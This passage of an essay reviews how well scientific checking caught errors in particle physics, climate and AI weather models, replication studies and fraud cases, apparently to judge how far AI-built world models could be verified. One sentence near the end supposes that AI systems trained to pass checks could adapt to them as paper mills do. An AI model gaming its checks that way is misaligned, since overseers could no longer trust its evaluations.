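Later measurements of the Higgs boson's mass agree well. The CMS Collaboration recently reported 125.065 ± 0.088 GeV in *How much does the Higgs boson weigh?*. In *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data*, Fischer, Haller and colleagues (2026) use an average from both teams of 125.13 ± 0.11 GeV. They also find that the mass fits well with the measured properties of other particles, which adds to the evidence from the bumps in the two detectors' data.

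### OPERA: critics who had not seen the equipment

A blind analysis failed to catch the timing fault that made OPERA's neutrinos appear to travel faster than light, and the result, at about six sigma, passed the usual threshold for a discovery.

Outsiders had strong reasons for doubt months before the team found the fault. In 1987, neutrinos from a star that exploded about 168,000 light-years away reached Earth within hours of its light. If they had travelled as fast as OPERA's neutrinos seemed to, they would have arrived more than three years before the light. This evidence was not conclusive, because the star's neutrinos had much less energy. But within a week of the announcement, the theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos as fast as OPERA's would lose much of their energy by emitting electrons and positrons. The neighbouring experiment ICARUS looked for this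 loss in October 2011 and did not find it.

These critics could show that something was probably wrong, but only the OPERA team could examine its cables and other equipment to find out what.

### The W boson: a disagreement without an explanation

Physicists have not yet traced the error in a more recent dispute, over the mass of the W boson. This particle carries the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, and the Standard Model predicts its mass from other measured quantities. In April 2022 CDF, one of the two Tevatron experiments, published the most precise measurement of the mass so far, which was about seven sigma above the prediction. Heavy undiscovered particles could have caused the difference.

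Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar (2026), in *Mass and Width of the W Boson*, give the latest figures, in MeV (thousandths of a GeV):

| Source | Accelerator | Mass of the W boson (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| LEP experiments, combined | LEP (CERN) | 80,376 ± 33 |
| D0 | Tevatron | 80,383 ± 23 |
| LHCb | LHC | 80,354 ± 32 |
| ATLAS | LHC | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 |
| CMS | LHC | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |
| World average without CDF | | 80,362.5 ± 7.7 |
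| CDF | Tevatron | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |
| Standard Model prediction | | 80,357 ± 6 |

CDF's value is only about 0.09% higher than CMS's, but the difference is far larger than the stated uncertainties allow. A working group with members from all the hadron-collider experiments, including CDF, compared the results in May 2026. The measurements' probability of compatibility is 0.06% with CDF included and 96.9% without it. The higher figure alone does not prove CDF wrong, because removing the most discordant value always improves agreement. Stronger evidence is that five other results, from three accelerators, agree with one another. Fischer and colleagues adjusted CDF's result to the same theoretical assumptions as the rest, found it almost four sigma away from them, and left it out of their analysis.

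The CMS measurement came closest to matching CDF's precision. *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (Chekhovsky, Hayrapetyan and colleagues, 2026) has 2,378 authors, although IFLScience reports that a core group of 30 people from ten institutions led the work. Chekhovsky and colleagues analysed 117 million events in which a W boson had apparently decayed into a muon and a neutrino. The neutrino escapes the detector, so they had to infer the mass from the muons' momentum. To test the method, they took Z bosons that had decayed into two muons, ignored one muon as if it were a neutrino, and recovered the known mass of the Z.

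A random offset of up to 500 MeV in either direction hid the measured W boson mass from the researchers until they had settled their methods. This mattered because many physicists hoped for a particular result. Kenneth Long, who led the study, told Dumé (2026) that the outcome was "just a huge relief" (*New W boson mass measurement agrees with Standard Model predictions*).

In September 2024 Fermilab, CDF's host laboratory, announced in *New results from the CMS experiment* that the mystery of the W boson's mass was solved. CDF disagrees. According to CERN Courier's *CDF addresses W-mass doubt* (2025), a new study of muons from cosmic rays supported CDF's stated accuracy of 25 parts per million for its tracking chamber. Ashutosh Kotwal, who carried out the study, had also presented the original result at Fermilab in the seminar *High-Precision Measurement of the W Boson Mass with the CDF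 II Detector* (2022). The study was therefore a further test of the same instrument by someone who had worked on the measurement, rather than an outside check.

There are some clues to where the difference comes from. An earlier CDF result, from a quarter of the data, was 80,387 MeV and agreed with the other experiments. When the team reanalysed that quarter with a better understanding of its tracking and of the proton's structure, the value rose by 13.5 MeV, less than a third of the gap between the two CDF results. The review *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) traces the change mainly to decays into muons, and suggests that only new measurements or an independent reanalysis of CDF's data might resolve the discrepancy.

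Shared theory also complicates the comparison. Each team's analysis needs a model of how W bosons are moving when they decay. *Electroweak physics and long-lived particles at LHCb* (2026) describes a way to publish the corrected muon data separately, so that physicists can later replace the theory without repeating the experiment. So far LHCb has tried this only on a small set of data from 2017.

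### Why the Higgs result was easier to trust

CDF and OPERA both used blind analysis and both passed five sigma, so these precautions cannot explain why the Higgs result held up and OPERA's did not. The clearest difference is that, in the Higgs case, a competent rival team with its own detector found the same particle at the same mass. The theory also helped by specifying in advance what the teams should find. OPERA's claim conflicted with a well-tested theory, which gave outsiders a reason to look for a mistake.

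OPERA's physicists could find their mistake only by inspecting the connector that had failed, which was possible because the experiment was still running. CDF's physicists can reanalyse their data, but they cannot take new data with the same detector because the Tevatron closed in 2011. After more than four years, nobody has explained the discrepancy.

The developers of a world model could copy much of this. They could choose the tests in advance, have two teams build separate models from different data, and give each team full access to the other's work. But thousands of people spent years checking the single claim that the Higgs boson exists. A world model for a national power grid would contain many thousands of claims, and rival teams would check few of them.

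## Weather and climate models: what successful prediction can and cannot show

Climate scientists depend on models that contain many thousands of claims, most of which no rival team has tested individually. Of existing models, climate models are the most similar to an AI-built world model. Specialists in different fields write the parts, none of them understands the whole, and governments use the models to plan for conditions that nobody has observed. Because scientists have no second Earth to experiment on, much of the confidence in these models has to come from predictions that came true.

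### Building and testing a climate model

A climate model divides the atmosphere and the oceans into boxes, often about 100 kilometres wide. For each box, a computer applies the laws that govern how air and water move and carry heat, and repeats the calculation for every half hour or so of simulated time. Other parts of the model simulate sea ice, soil and vegetation.

A thundercloud is far smaller than such a box, so the computer cannot calculate its behaviour directly from the laws. Instead, modellers use a formula that takes the box's temperature, humidity and wind and estimates the average effect of all the clouds in it. These formulas contain numbers that theory does not fix, such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain. Modellers tune these numbers, adjusting them until the simulated climate resembles the observed one.

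Since 1995, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has collected results from modelling groups around the world in a standard format. For its sixth round, CMIP6, each group had to run four baseline experiments and a simulation of the climate since 1850, according to *The impact of the spatial resolution of wind data* (2024), a study of wind power. Researchers then compare the simulations with observations. Good agreement with past observations is weaker evidence than it seems, because modellers may have used the same observations to tune their formulas.

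### Fifty years of warming forecasts

Forecasts of the future avoid this problem, but they take decades to check. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened next. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, within the uncertainties. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

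A projection can fail because the model's physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than its builders assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared how much each model warmed for a given forcing. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre. Their measure was

$$T_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times} \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

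where $\Delta T$ is the warming, $\Delta F$ is the increase in forcing from human activity, and $F_{2\times}$ is 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the temperature rises by 0.5°C while the forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the result is 1.85°C. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is the 1988 projection by NASA's James Hansen, whose middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons. Correcting for the difference in forcing leaves an excess of about 21% (1.54 / 1.27), which is within the uncertainty.

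Adjusting for forcing after the event could be a way of rescuing failed forecasts, but here it also made a successful one fail. A 1970 projection matched the observed temperatures until the researchers took its forcing into account. It came from one of several early models that were too sensitive because they assumed the atmosphere responds to forcing at once, although the oceans delay the warming. These models also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled out, so checking only the predicted temperatures would not have revealed either.

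Hausfather and colleagues concluded on the scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) that current models are probably "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". The evidence for this is good for global temperature, but that is a single, slowly changing average, and a model can get it right and still be wrong about rainfall in Spain. They also describe virtually all of the models they tested as obsolete for practical purposes. The track record therefore supports the physics that old and new models share more than it supports any software now in use. An AI-built world model that changed every week would have the same problem, because its developers would have replaced the version that made a long-range forecast before anyone could check the result.

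### Dozens of models, far fewer opinions

The climate scientist Reto Knutti has spent years showing that agreement among dozens of models from different countries provides fewer independent checks than the number of models suggests. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, sorted models by how similar their simulated temperatures or rainfall were. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did successive versions of one model and models that used the same atmospheric component. A sequel by Knutti, Masson and Andrew Gettelman, also called *Climate model genealogy* (2013), found that most models in the next generation were strongly tied to their predecessors and that some groups exchanged code. They wrote that this interdependence "largely goes unnoticed".

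Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, put a number on the problem. They compared the errors of 24 models on 35 features of the present climate, such as rainfall and cloud cover. If every pair of models has errors with correlation $r$, then by one of their two methods $M$ models contain as much information as

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\,r^2}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 24 models count as about eight, and a thousand models would count as only 11. For the real models, whose correlations varied, the two methods gave 7.5 and 9. These figures also leave out the errors that all the models had in common, because Pennell and Reichler had subtracted them first. When they put them back, the method that had given 7.5 gave three or four.

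Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, traced the code of 167 models and sorted them into 12 main families. A summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) reports that the three largest families account for about 70% of the models in CMIP6, up from 52% in the previous round. The two largest families include both high and low estimates of future warming, partly because each modelling group tunes its own version of the shared code. But all six CMIP6 models descended from one British model had very similar cloud behaviour and warmed more than average.

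### Models that warmed too fast

Some of the CMIP6 models were "hot", meaning that they had a high climate sensitivity. A model's climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm in the model if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18% of the new models had a sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous round.

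Researchers recognised the problem with the new models from other evidence, since comparing models with one another could not have shown whether the new ones were right. The most sensitive models reproduced the past century's temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age did poorly there too. A 2020 review combined historical measurements, traces of ancient climates and studies of individual processes, and estimated a two-in-three probability that the sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 4.1°C.

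Before its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had mostly used equally weighted averages of the models. In that report, it gave more weight to models that matched past warming and combined them with a simpler model set to the best estimate of sensitivity. Its projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain average. Carbon Brief's writers, who had helped to raise the alarm, did not want to discard the hot models, because they are useful for studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes.

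Kuma and colleagues' family tree helps to explain the rise in average sensitivity from one round to the next, which came mainly from the British family and a similar number of models from one American family. When the researchers gave large families less weight, the average fell by about 0.25°C. If every group had borrowed the same treatment of clouds, the models would have agreed on too much warming, and only evidence from outside the models could have exposed the mistake.

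Choosing models by their past performance also has limits. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no subset of an earlier generation of models that predicted temperature significantly better than the full set. Statisticians are still working on how to weight models. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) scores each CMIP6 model on observations held back from the fitting, to reduce reliance on expert judgement.

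### AI weather models and storms they have never seen

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, so their models have a much fuller track record than climate models do. Since 2022, AI models have matched or beaten the best physics-based weather models on average, and they run thousands of times faster. Most of them are neural networks that learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and uses that prediction as the starting point for the next. Its developers don't program in equations for air or heat. In the ranking of world models by Dalrymple and colleagues, such a network would be a level 1 model, a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.

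A daily score mostly reflects ordinary weather. Safety depends more on out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. To create such cases for *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI model FourCastNet without the strongest tropical cyclones in its data. They deleted every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above on the five-category scale. That was a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version from which they removed a random quarter but no strong storms. They then tested both on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

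The two versions did equally well on ordinary weather and weak storms, so an evaluator who had only those scores could not have told them apart. On the Category 5 storms, the control version forecast the strengthening fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. In forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, each storm deepened until it was near the 988-hectopascal limit, and then the deepening almost stopped. When the forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than that, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output showed that anything was wrong.

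The researchers also trained versions of the model on data that left out strong storms from just one ocean. The version trained without those in the western Pacific could still forecast some of the strongest storms there, apparently from what it had learned in the Atlantic. Training on winter storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, did not help, probably because those storms draw their energy from a different process. So the network could apply a mechanism learned in one ocean to another, but could not extend it from weaker storms to stronger ones. Sun and colleagues tested only one AI model, though they expected others to behave similarly.

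### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Two comparisons from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about AI forecasts of real weather records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on heat, cold and wind that exceeded every value for the same place and month in their training data. The leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, was more accurate than the AI models at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin of the record, as if the old record loosely limited each forecast. The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, so one would have been a poor check on another. They may have shared these errors because they had all learned from the same data.

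In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in the earlier tests gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, so their best answer was the average of the possible outcomes. If temperatures of 36°C and 40°C are equally likely, such a model should forecast 38°C. If the old record is 39°C, it would never predict a new one, however accurately it had captured the odds. The physics-based model instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which may well break the record.

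Wessel and colleagues compared newer AI models that produce dozens of possible outcomes with the European centre's set of 50 physics-based runs. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records over land were hotter than all 50 physics-based runs, while 9% to 17% were hotter than all the runs from Google's WeatherNext 2. Routinely correcting the physics-based forecasts with statistics lowered their share to a similar level, but the AI models still gave better probabilities.

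The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are scored against, and scores for predicting extremes can be no more accurate than the measurements of those extremes. The two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, counted by place and time, but share only 317,268. Against the first reconstruction, the AI models lost most of their lead. Against data from 5,778 weather stations, they were ahead again but still missed about half of the records.

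Wessel and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out a problem with extrapolation, and their result is compatible with the cyclone experiment. Temperatures of 40°C broke records in London in July 2022 but are familiar in Madrid, so a network could have learned about such heat from other places. An AI model forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in April 2024 in this way, according to *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. In the cyclone experiment, the data that Sun and colleagues left in contained nothing comparable to a Category 5 storm from any region.

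AI forecasting of tropical cyclones has improved unevenly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based runs did, but underestimated their strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a specialised version, also trained on a worldwide database of past cyclones, forecasts a storm's track, strength and size as accurately as leading operational models do a day or more closer to the event. This large improvement came from giving the model more information about strong storms, and it does not show how the model would handle a storm more extreme than any in the database.

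### The rule of three

The $3/N$ limit that made the grid controller so slow to test comes from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended what statisticians call the rule of three to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths. Under this rule, the true death rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 operations without a death.

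| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 20 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 | 2.7 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 82 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 8,200 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so a developer would need about 4.7 million trials to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

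The trials must also be independent and representative of the conditions in which people will use the system. Zhang and colleagues had 162,751 heat records for 2020, but one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring places for days, so the number of separate events was far smaller. Testing on ordinary days can also miss rare conditions. If a model fails whenever a certain condition occurs, and that condition occurs on one day in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 days of testing will not include it ($0.999^{1000}$).

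Testing only the dangerous cases makes better use of each trial, but there are few of them. If a model had perfectly forecast all 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, its failure rate on such storms could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 perfectly forecast storms, or about 90 years at the same rate, and the climate would have changed by then.

A track record alone cannot support a guarantee about rare disasters. Running many copies of a system gives more evidence about faults that strike each copy separately. Ten thousand controllers would complete three million days of operation in ten months, but a solar storm that hit them all would count as only one trial.

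Developers can also generate rare events artificially. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes to the conditions from which Hurricane Fiona developed in 2022 that would turn it towards the east coast of the United States. The resulting storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Such storms could reveal weaknesses in a forecasting system or a flood defence. However many are generated, they would not establish a real-world failure rate, because their behaviour and likelihood both depend on the model that produced them.

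### Physical laws where there is no track record

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI can reasonably reply that engineers calculate the load that would break a bridge without seeing it collapse, and that known physical laws hold in conditions nobody has observed. This is why Dalrymple puts such weight on short, well-tested theories. Meteorologists reason in the same way. Ning Lin and Kerry Emanuel brought the term "gray swan" into climate science, using it for a storm that history alone would not predict but that physical knowledge can make foreseeable. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* describes how they combined physical models with historical data to estimate storm surges, including ones with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year. Few places have tide records long enough to check such an estimate directly.

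Some extrapolations of this kind are very secure. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so air that is 3°C warmer can hold about 22% more ($1.07^3$), even over a city where no one has ever measured air that warm. Zhang and colleagues think physical principles also explain why the physics-based model's forecasts were not capped near the old records.

Prior knowledge can substitute for trials in the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by the statisticians Robert Winkler, James Smith and Dennis Fryback, covers cases in which nobody has seen a failure. In one standard version of the calculation, prior knowledge equivalent to $b$ failure-free trials lowers the bound from $3/n$ to about $3/(n+b)$. A developer with 1,000 real trials could justify a bound of one in a million if physical theory were equivalent to another 2,999,000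 failure-free trials.

It is hard to show that the theory deserves so much trust. Suppose an approximation has a 1% chance of breaking down in the conditions that matter, and that if it does, the system fails once in 100 trials. This alone adds a risk of one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), a hundred times the promised bound.

The hot climate models show where such breakdowns are likely. They used the same laws of motion and energy as other models but simulated too much warming, largely because of how they represented clouds. The European centre's forecasts also relied on physical laws, and they missed heat records in 2022. In both cases the weak points were probably the approximations that link the laws to a particular cloud or patch of ground. Modellers had fitted many of these approximations to conditions they had already observed.

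Climate scientists can see in a model's code which lines express the conservation of energy and which contain a tuned formula for clouds. A trained network like FourCastNet has no such division. If an AI wrote its world model as explicit code, auditors could look for the same division there. They could accept that a conservation law holds in a storm stronger than any on record, but ask for evidence from comparable storms wherever the AI had fitted a formula to past data.

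## Failed replications and fraud: when scientific institutions did not catch errors

The argument from science assumes that scientists who divide up the work of checking will find most of the serious mistakes. Particle physicists and climate scientists have often done so. But in psychology, the other social sciences and laboratory biology, journals published peer-reviewed results for decades before anyone systematically repeated a large sample of them. When researchers did, about half the repetitions failed, and in some projects many more did.

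### Repeating a hundred psychology experiments

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration reported 100 replications by 270 contributors. To stop teams from picking easy targets, the organisers offered them only articles from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. They started with the first 20 articles in each journal and added ten at a time when the remaining ones were hard to match with a team. Each team normally repeated the last experiment in its article, because the first is more often a preliminary demonstration. The teams used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original authors to comment on the design, and publicly registered their plans before collecting data.

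In these fields, a result usually counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Of the 100 original studies, 97 reported a significant effect. In the replications, only 35 of those effects (36%) were significant in the same direction. If all 97 had been real and as large as reported, about 89 should have been significant again. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell by about half, from 0.403 to 0.197.

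Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did. The strength of the original evidence predicted replication much better than the original team's experience and expertise did. Hardwig's layperson, who checks an expert's reputation before believing a claim, would have learned little by doing so here, at least among authors already published in these journals.

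### Larger projects with similar results

SCORE, a project funded by the US military's research agency DARPA, has since extended the test to other social sciences. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Counting each paper once, 49% replicated. The rate varied from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, although only 13 papers were about education. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small replication samples cannot explain most of the failures, because the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. In almost 10% of papers, the new data showed a significant effect that contradicted the original pattern.

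The replication rate depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates between 28.6% and 74.8%. The highest came from pooling the new data with the original data, which means a weak replication can count as a success if the original result was strong.

Other SCORE teams checked papers without collecting new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When researchers reran the analyses of 143 papers, they got precisely the published result for 54% and at least roughly the same result for 74%. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts per paper each chose their own way to answer the same question with the same data. About a quarter of these analyses led to a different conclusion from the published one.

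The newest evidence from biology is worse. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026) tested experiments from articles published between 1998 and 2017 that used any of three common laboratory methods, such as a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. Fifty-six laboratories repeated the experiments without knowing the original results or who had obtained them. A committee that could not see the new results rejected more than a third of the replications, mostly because they departed from the plan or had design flaws, and kept 90 replications of 45 experiments. Between 20% and 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria the team applied. The median difference between the two groups in an experiment was 80% in the originals and 8% in the replications.

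Some of these failures may be the replicators' fault. Their measurements varied more than they had planned for, so some of their samples were too small. Even among experiments with adequate samples, however, the success rate by statistical significance was only 26%. Laboratories repeating the same experiment also disagreed with one another. Because these laboratories had no incentive to find any particular result, the organisers attributed part of the problem to the technical difficulty of the methods in an interview with eLife, *Reproducibility*.

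### How unreliable results got through

Researchers and journals have little reason to publish experiments that found no effect. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 90% of the claims were statistically significant. Someone who reads only the published papers cannot tell how many attempts it took to get a significant result.

Flexible analysis gives a researcher many chances to find a significant result in a single experiment. The researcher can leave out unusual participants, add a control variable or switch to another outcome, and each choice may be defensible. If there is no real effect and the researcher tries five independent analyses, the chance that at least one will be significant is 23% ($1 - 0.95^5$), not 5%. Physicists analyse their data blind to avoid this, but the practice is not customary in most other fields.

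Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Suppose the true correlation between two traits is 0.2, and a psychologist measures 40 people. The chance of detecting the correlation, called the study's power, is only about one in four. A correlation must be at least 0.31 to count as significant in a sample that small, so any significant result will overstate the true correlation by more than half. A journal that prints only significant results will fill up with inflated effects even if every author is honest. This probably accounts for much of the drop in effect sizes in the replication projects.

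More frequent replication would have exposed these problems earlier, but researchers get little credit for it, and the Open Science Collaboration notes that journals may reject replications as unoriginal.

### How often a positive result is true

In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued that more than half of published research findings were probably false. His argument depends partly on how many of the hypotheses that scientists test are true to begin with. If that share is $\pi$ and the false-positive rate is $\alpha$, then

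$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{positive result}) = \frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi) \times \alpha}$$

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. They will detect 80 of the true ones and get 45 false positives from the other 900, so 64% of the positive results (80 / 125) will be true. If they then repeat all 125 studies independently, 64 true effects and about two false ones will test positive again, so 97% of the results that are positive twice will be true.

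| Share of hypotheses that are true | True positives per 1,000 tests | False positives per 1,000 tests | Chance that a positive result is true | Chance after one successful replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% | 97% |
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% | 72% |

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for psychology. The 2015 replications had an average power of 92%, so if a share $x$ of the 97 findings was real, the expected success rate was $0.92x + 0.05(1-x)$. Setting this equal to the observed 36% makes $x$ a little over a third. The true share is probably higher, because the teams calculated their power from the inflated original effects and would often have missed a real but smaller effect.

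The table's figures after replication are the best case, since they assume the two studies share no flaw. If half of the false positives come from a flaw that the replication repeats, the 97% falls to 73% and the 72% falls to 20%.

Scientists have traditionally chosen their hypotheses with some care because each test took a lot of money and labor. AI can produce hypotheses, and run some kinds of test, with very little of either. If an AI proposed a million hypotheses and 1% were true, testing them all with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would give 8,000 true discoveries and 49,500 false ones. Sorting them out would take 57,500 replications, and SCORE needed years to finish its replications of 164 papers.

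A stricter threshold removes most of the flukes. At the five sigma that particle physicists require, a million tests would produce, on average, fewer than one false positive by chance. Reaching that threshold with the same power takes only a little over four times as much data. But a stricter threshold doesn't correct shared flaws such as OPERA's faulty connector. An AI could also help by proposing better hypotheses. If half of them were true, a single positive result at the ordinary threshold would be right 94% of the time. Easily generated hypotheses therefore do harm mainly when a smaller share of them is true, or when they arrive faster than anyone can check them.

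### A physicist who invented his data

These calculations also assume that everyone reports what they found, but Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, did not. From about 2000 he claimed to have turned organic materials into superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Garisto's *September 2002* (2022) reports that by 2001 he was publishing a paper every eight days.

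Other laboratories tried to reproduce the results and failed. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes how excitement over the work still lasted more than two years. The failures might have meant only that the technique was hard to master, and Schön made his crucial insulating layers on a machine at his former university in Germany. A failed replication could therefore count against the person who attempted it. Doug Natelson, a physicist at Rice University who tried for months to repeat one result, told Garisto that he had thought of himself as a novice.

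Bell Labs managers heard of problems in autumn 2001 but blamed them on sloppy record-keeping. In spring 2002, physicists noticed that graphs in different papers, supposedly of different materials, looked alike. In some cases even the small bumps caused by random noise were identical. Durrani (2002), in *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*, traces the first suspicions to two papers in *Science* and one in *Nature*.

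Bell Labs appointed a committee, which delivered its *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) in September. The committee could not directly confirm or refute any of the claims, because Schön had deleted nearly all of his raw data, no working devices remained, and none of his coauthors had witnessed the most important results. It worked instead from the plotted numbers embedded in electronic drafts of his papers. In a paper on a superconducting plastic, the values on one curve were 3.96 times those on another, except at a single point. Schön admitted that he had replaced some measurements with curves calculated from formulas, but insisted that he had seen the effects. The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined and cleared all his coauthors of misconduct. *Scientific fraud found at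 Bell Labs* (Johnson, 2002) dates the falsified data to between 1998 and 2001.

Anyone could have seen the duplicated graphs in print, but no one was responsible for looking for them. Donald Levy, a journal editor, told Physics Today that referees must assume good faith, because evaluating a paper becomes almost impossible once they allow for fraud. The failed replications had raised doubts but settled nothing. Schön was caught because he was careless, and a forger who added fresh random noise to every curve would not have left this evidence. His coauthors' names also made the work look better checked than it was. Schön alone had handled almost everything he reported, whereas CMS members reviewed one another's analyses.

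### Fraud as a business

In 2002 Arthur Ramirez, who had tried to repeat some of Schön's work, argued in Physics Today against changing how science works because of "two anomalous cases", Schön's and one at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory. Fraud is harder to dismiss as an anomaly now that businesses called paper mills mass-produce and sell fabricated or worthless articles, often to researchers who need publications to get a job or a promotion.

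Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient*, collected 32,786 articles that other investigators suspected of coming from paper mills. The number of such articles has doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retractions and every 15 years for all scientific papers. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected articles that the researchers could trace in a large database of publications.

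These figures cover only detected fraud, so Richardson and colleagues expect the true amount to be much larger. They concede that part of the apparent growth may come from people looking harder for fraud.

Some editors seem to have taken part in the fraud. The researchers identified 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* with suspicious patterns, such as accepting far more papers that were later retracted than chance would explain. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones, and 25 of them had also written articles that the journal retracted. When an editor and an author cooperate, peer review no longer provides an independent check. The journal's head of publication ethics told Retraction Watch, in *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025), that the journal now screens papers, authors and editors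 more thoroughly. She added that the researchers could study *PLOS ONE* partly because it names the editor of each article and lets outsiders download its records in bulk, which few journals do.

Paper mills also adapt to enforcement. One broker, ARDA, advertised a list of journals in which it could guarantee publication. The database Scopus later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus-listed journals that ARDA was offering in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all journals in the database. ARDA replaced the dropped journals with others. Random errors don't adapt to checks, so a check's past success rate may be a poor predictor of how well it will work against people who have studied it. The same could be true of AI systems trained to pass checks, even if nobody intended them to cheat.

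Enforcement would have to improve a great deal to make cheating unprofitable. In one worked example from the mathematical model in *Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure*, dishonest researchers' share of funding dwindles away only once the detection rate reaches about 77%. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, points out that text-generating AI is pushing the cost of a fake paper towards zero while peer review remains expensive. He also expects machines to help catch fakes, for example by searching for implausible links between authors and editors.

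### What science corrected, and how long it took

Defenders of science can reply that scientists uncovered all of this themselves. Psychologists measured the failure rate in psychology, physicists caught Schön, and Richardson and colleagues relied on volunteers who flag suspicious papers online. Many social science journals have since begun to require authors to share their data and code, and the Center for Open Science thinks papers published after 2018 may do better than those SCORE tested.

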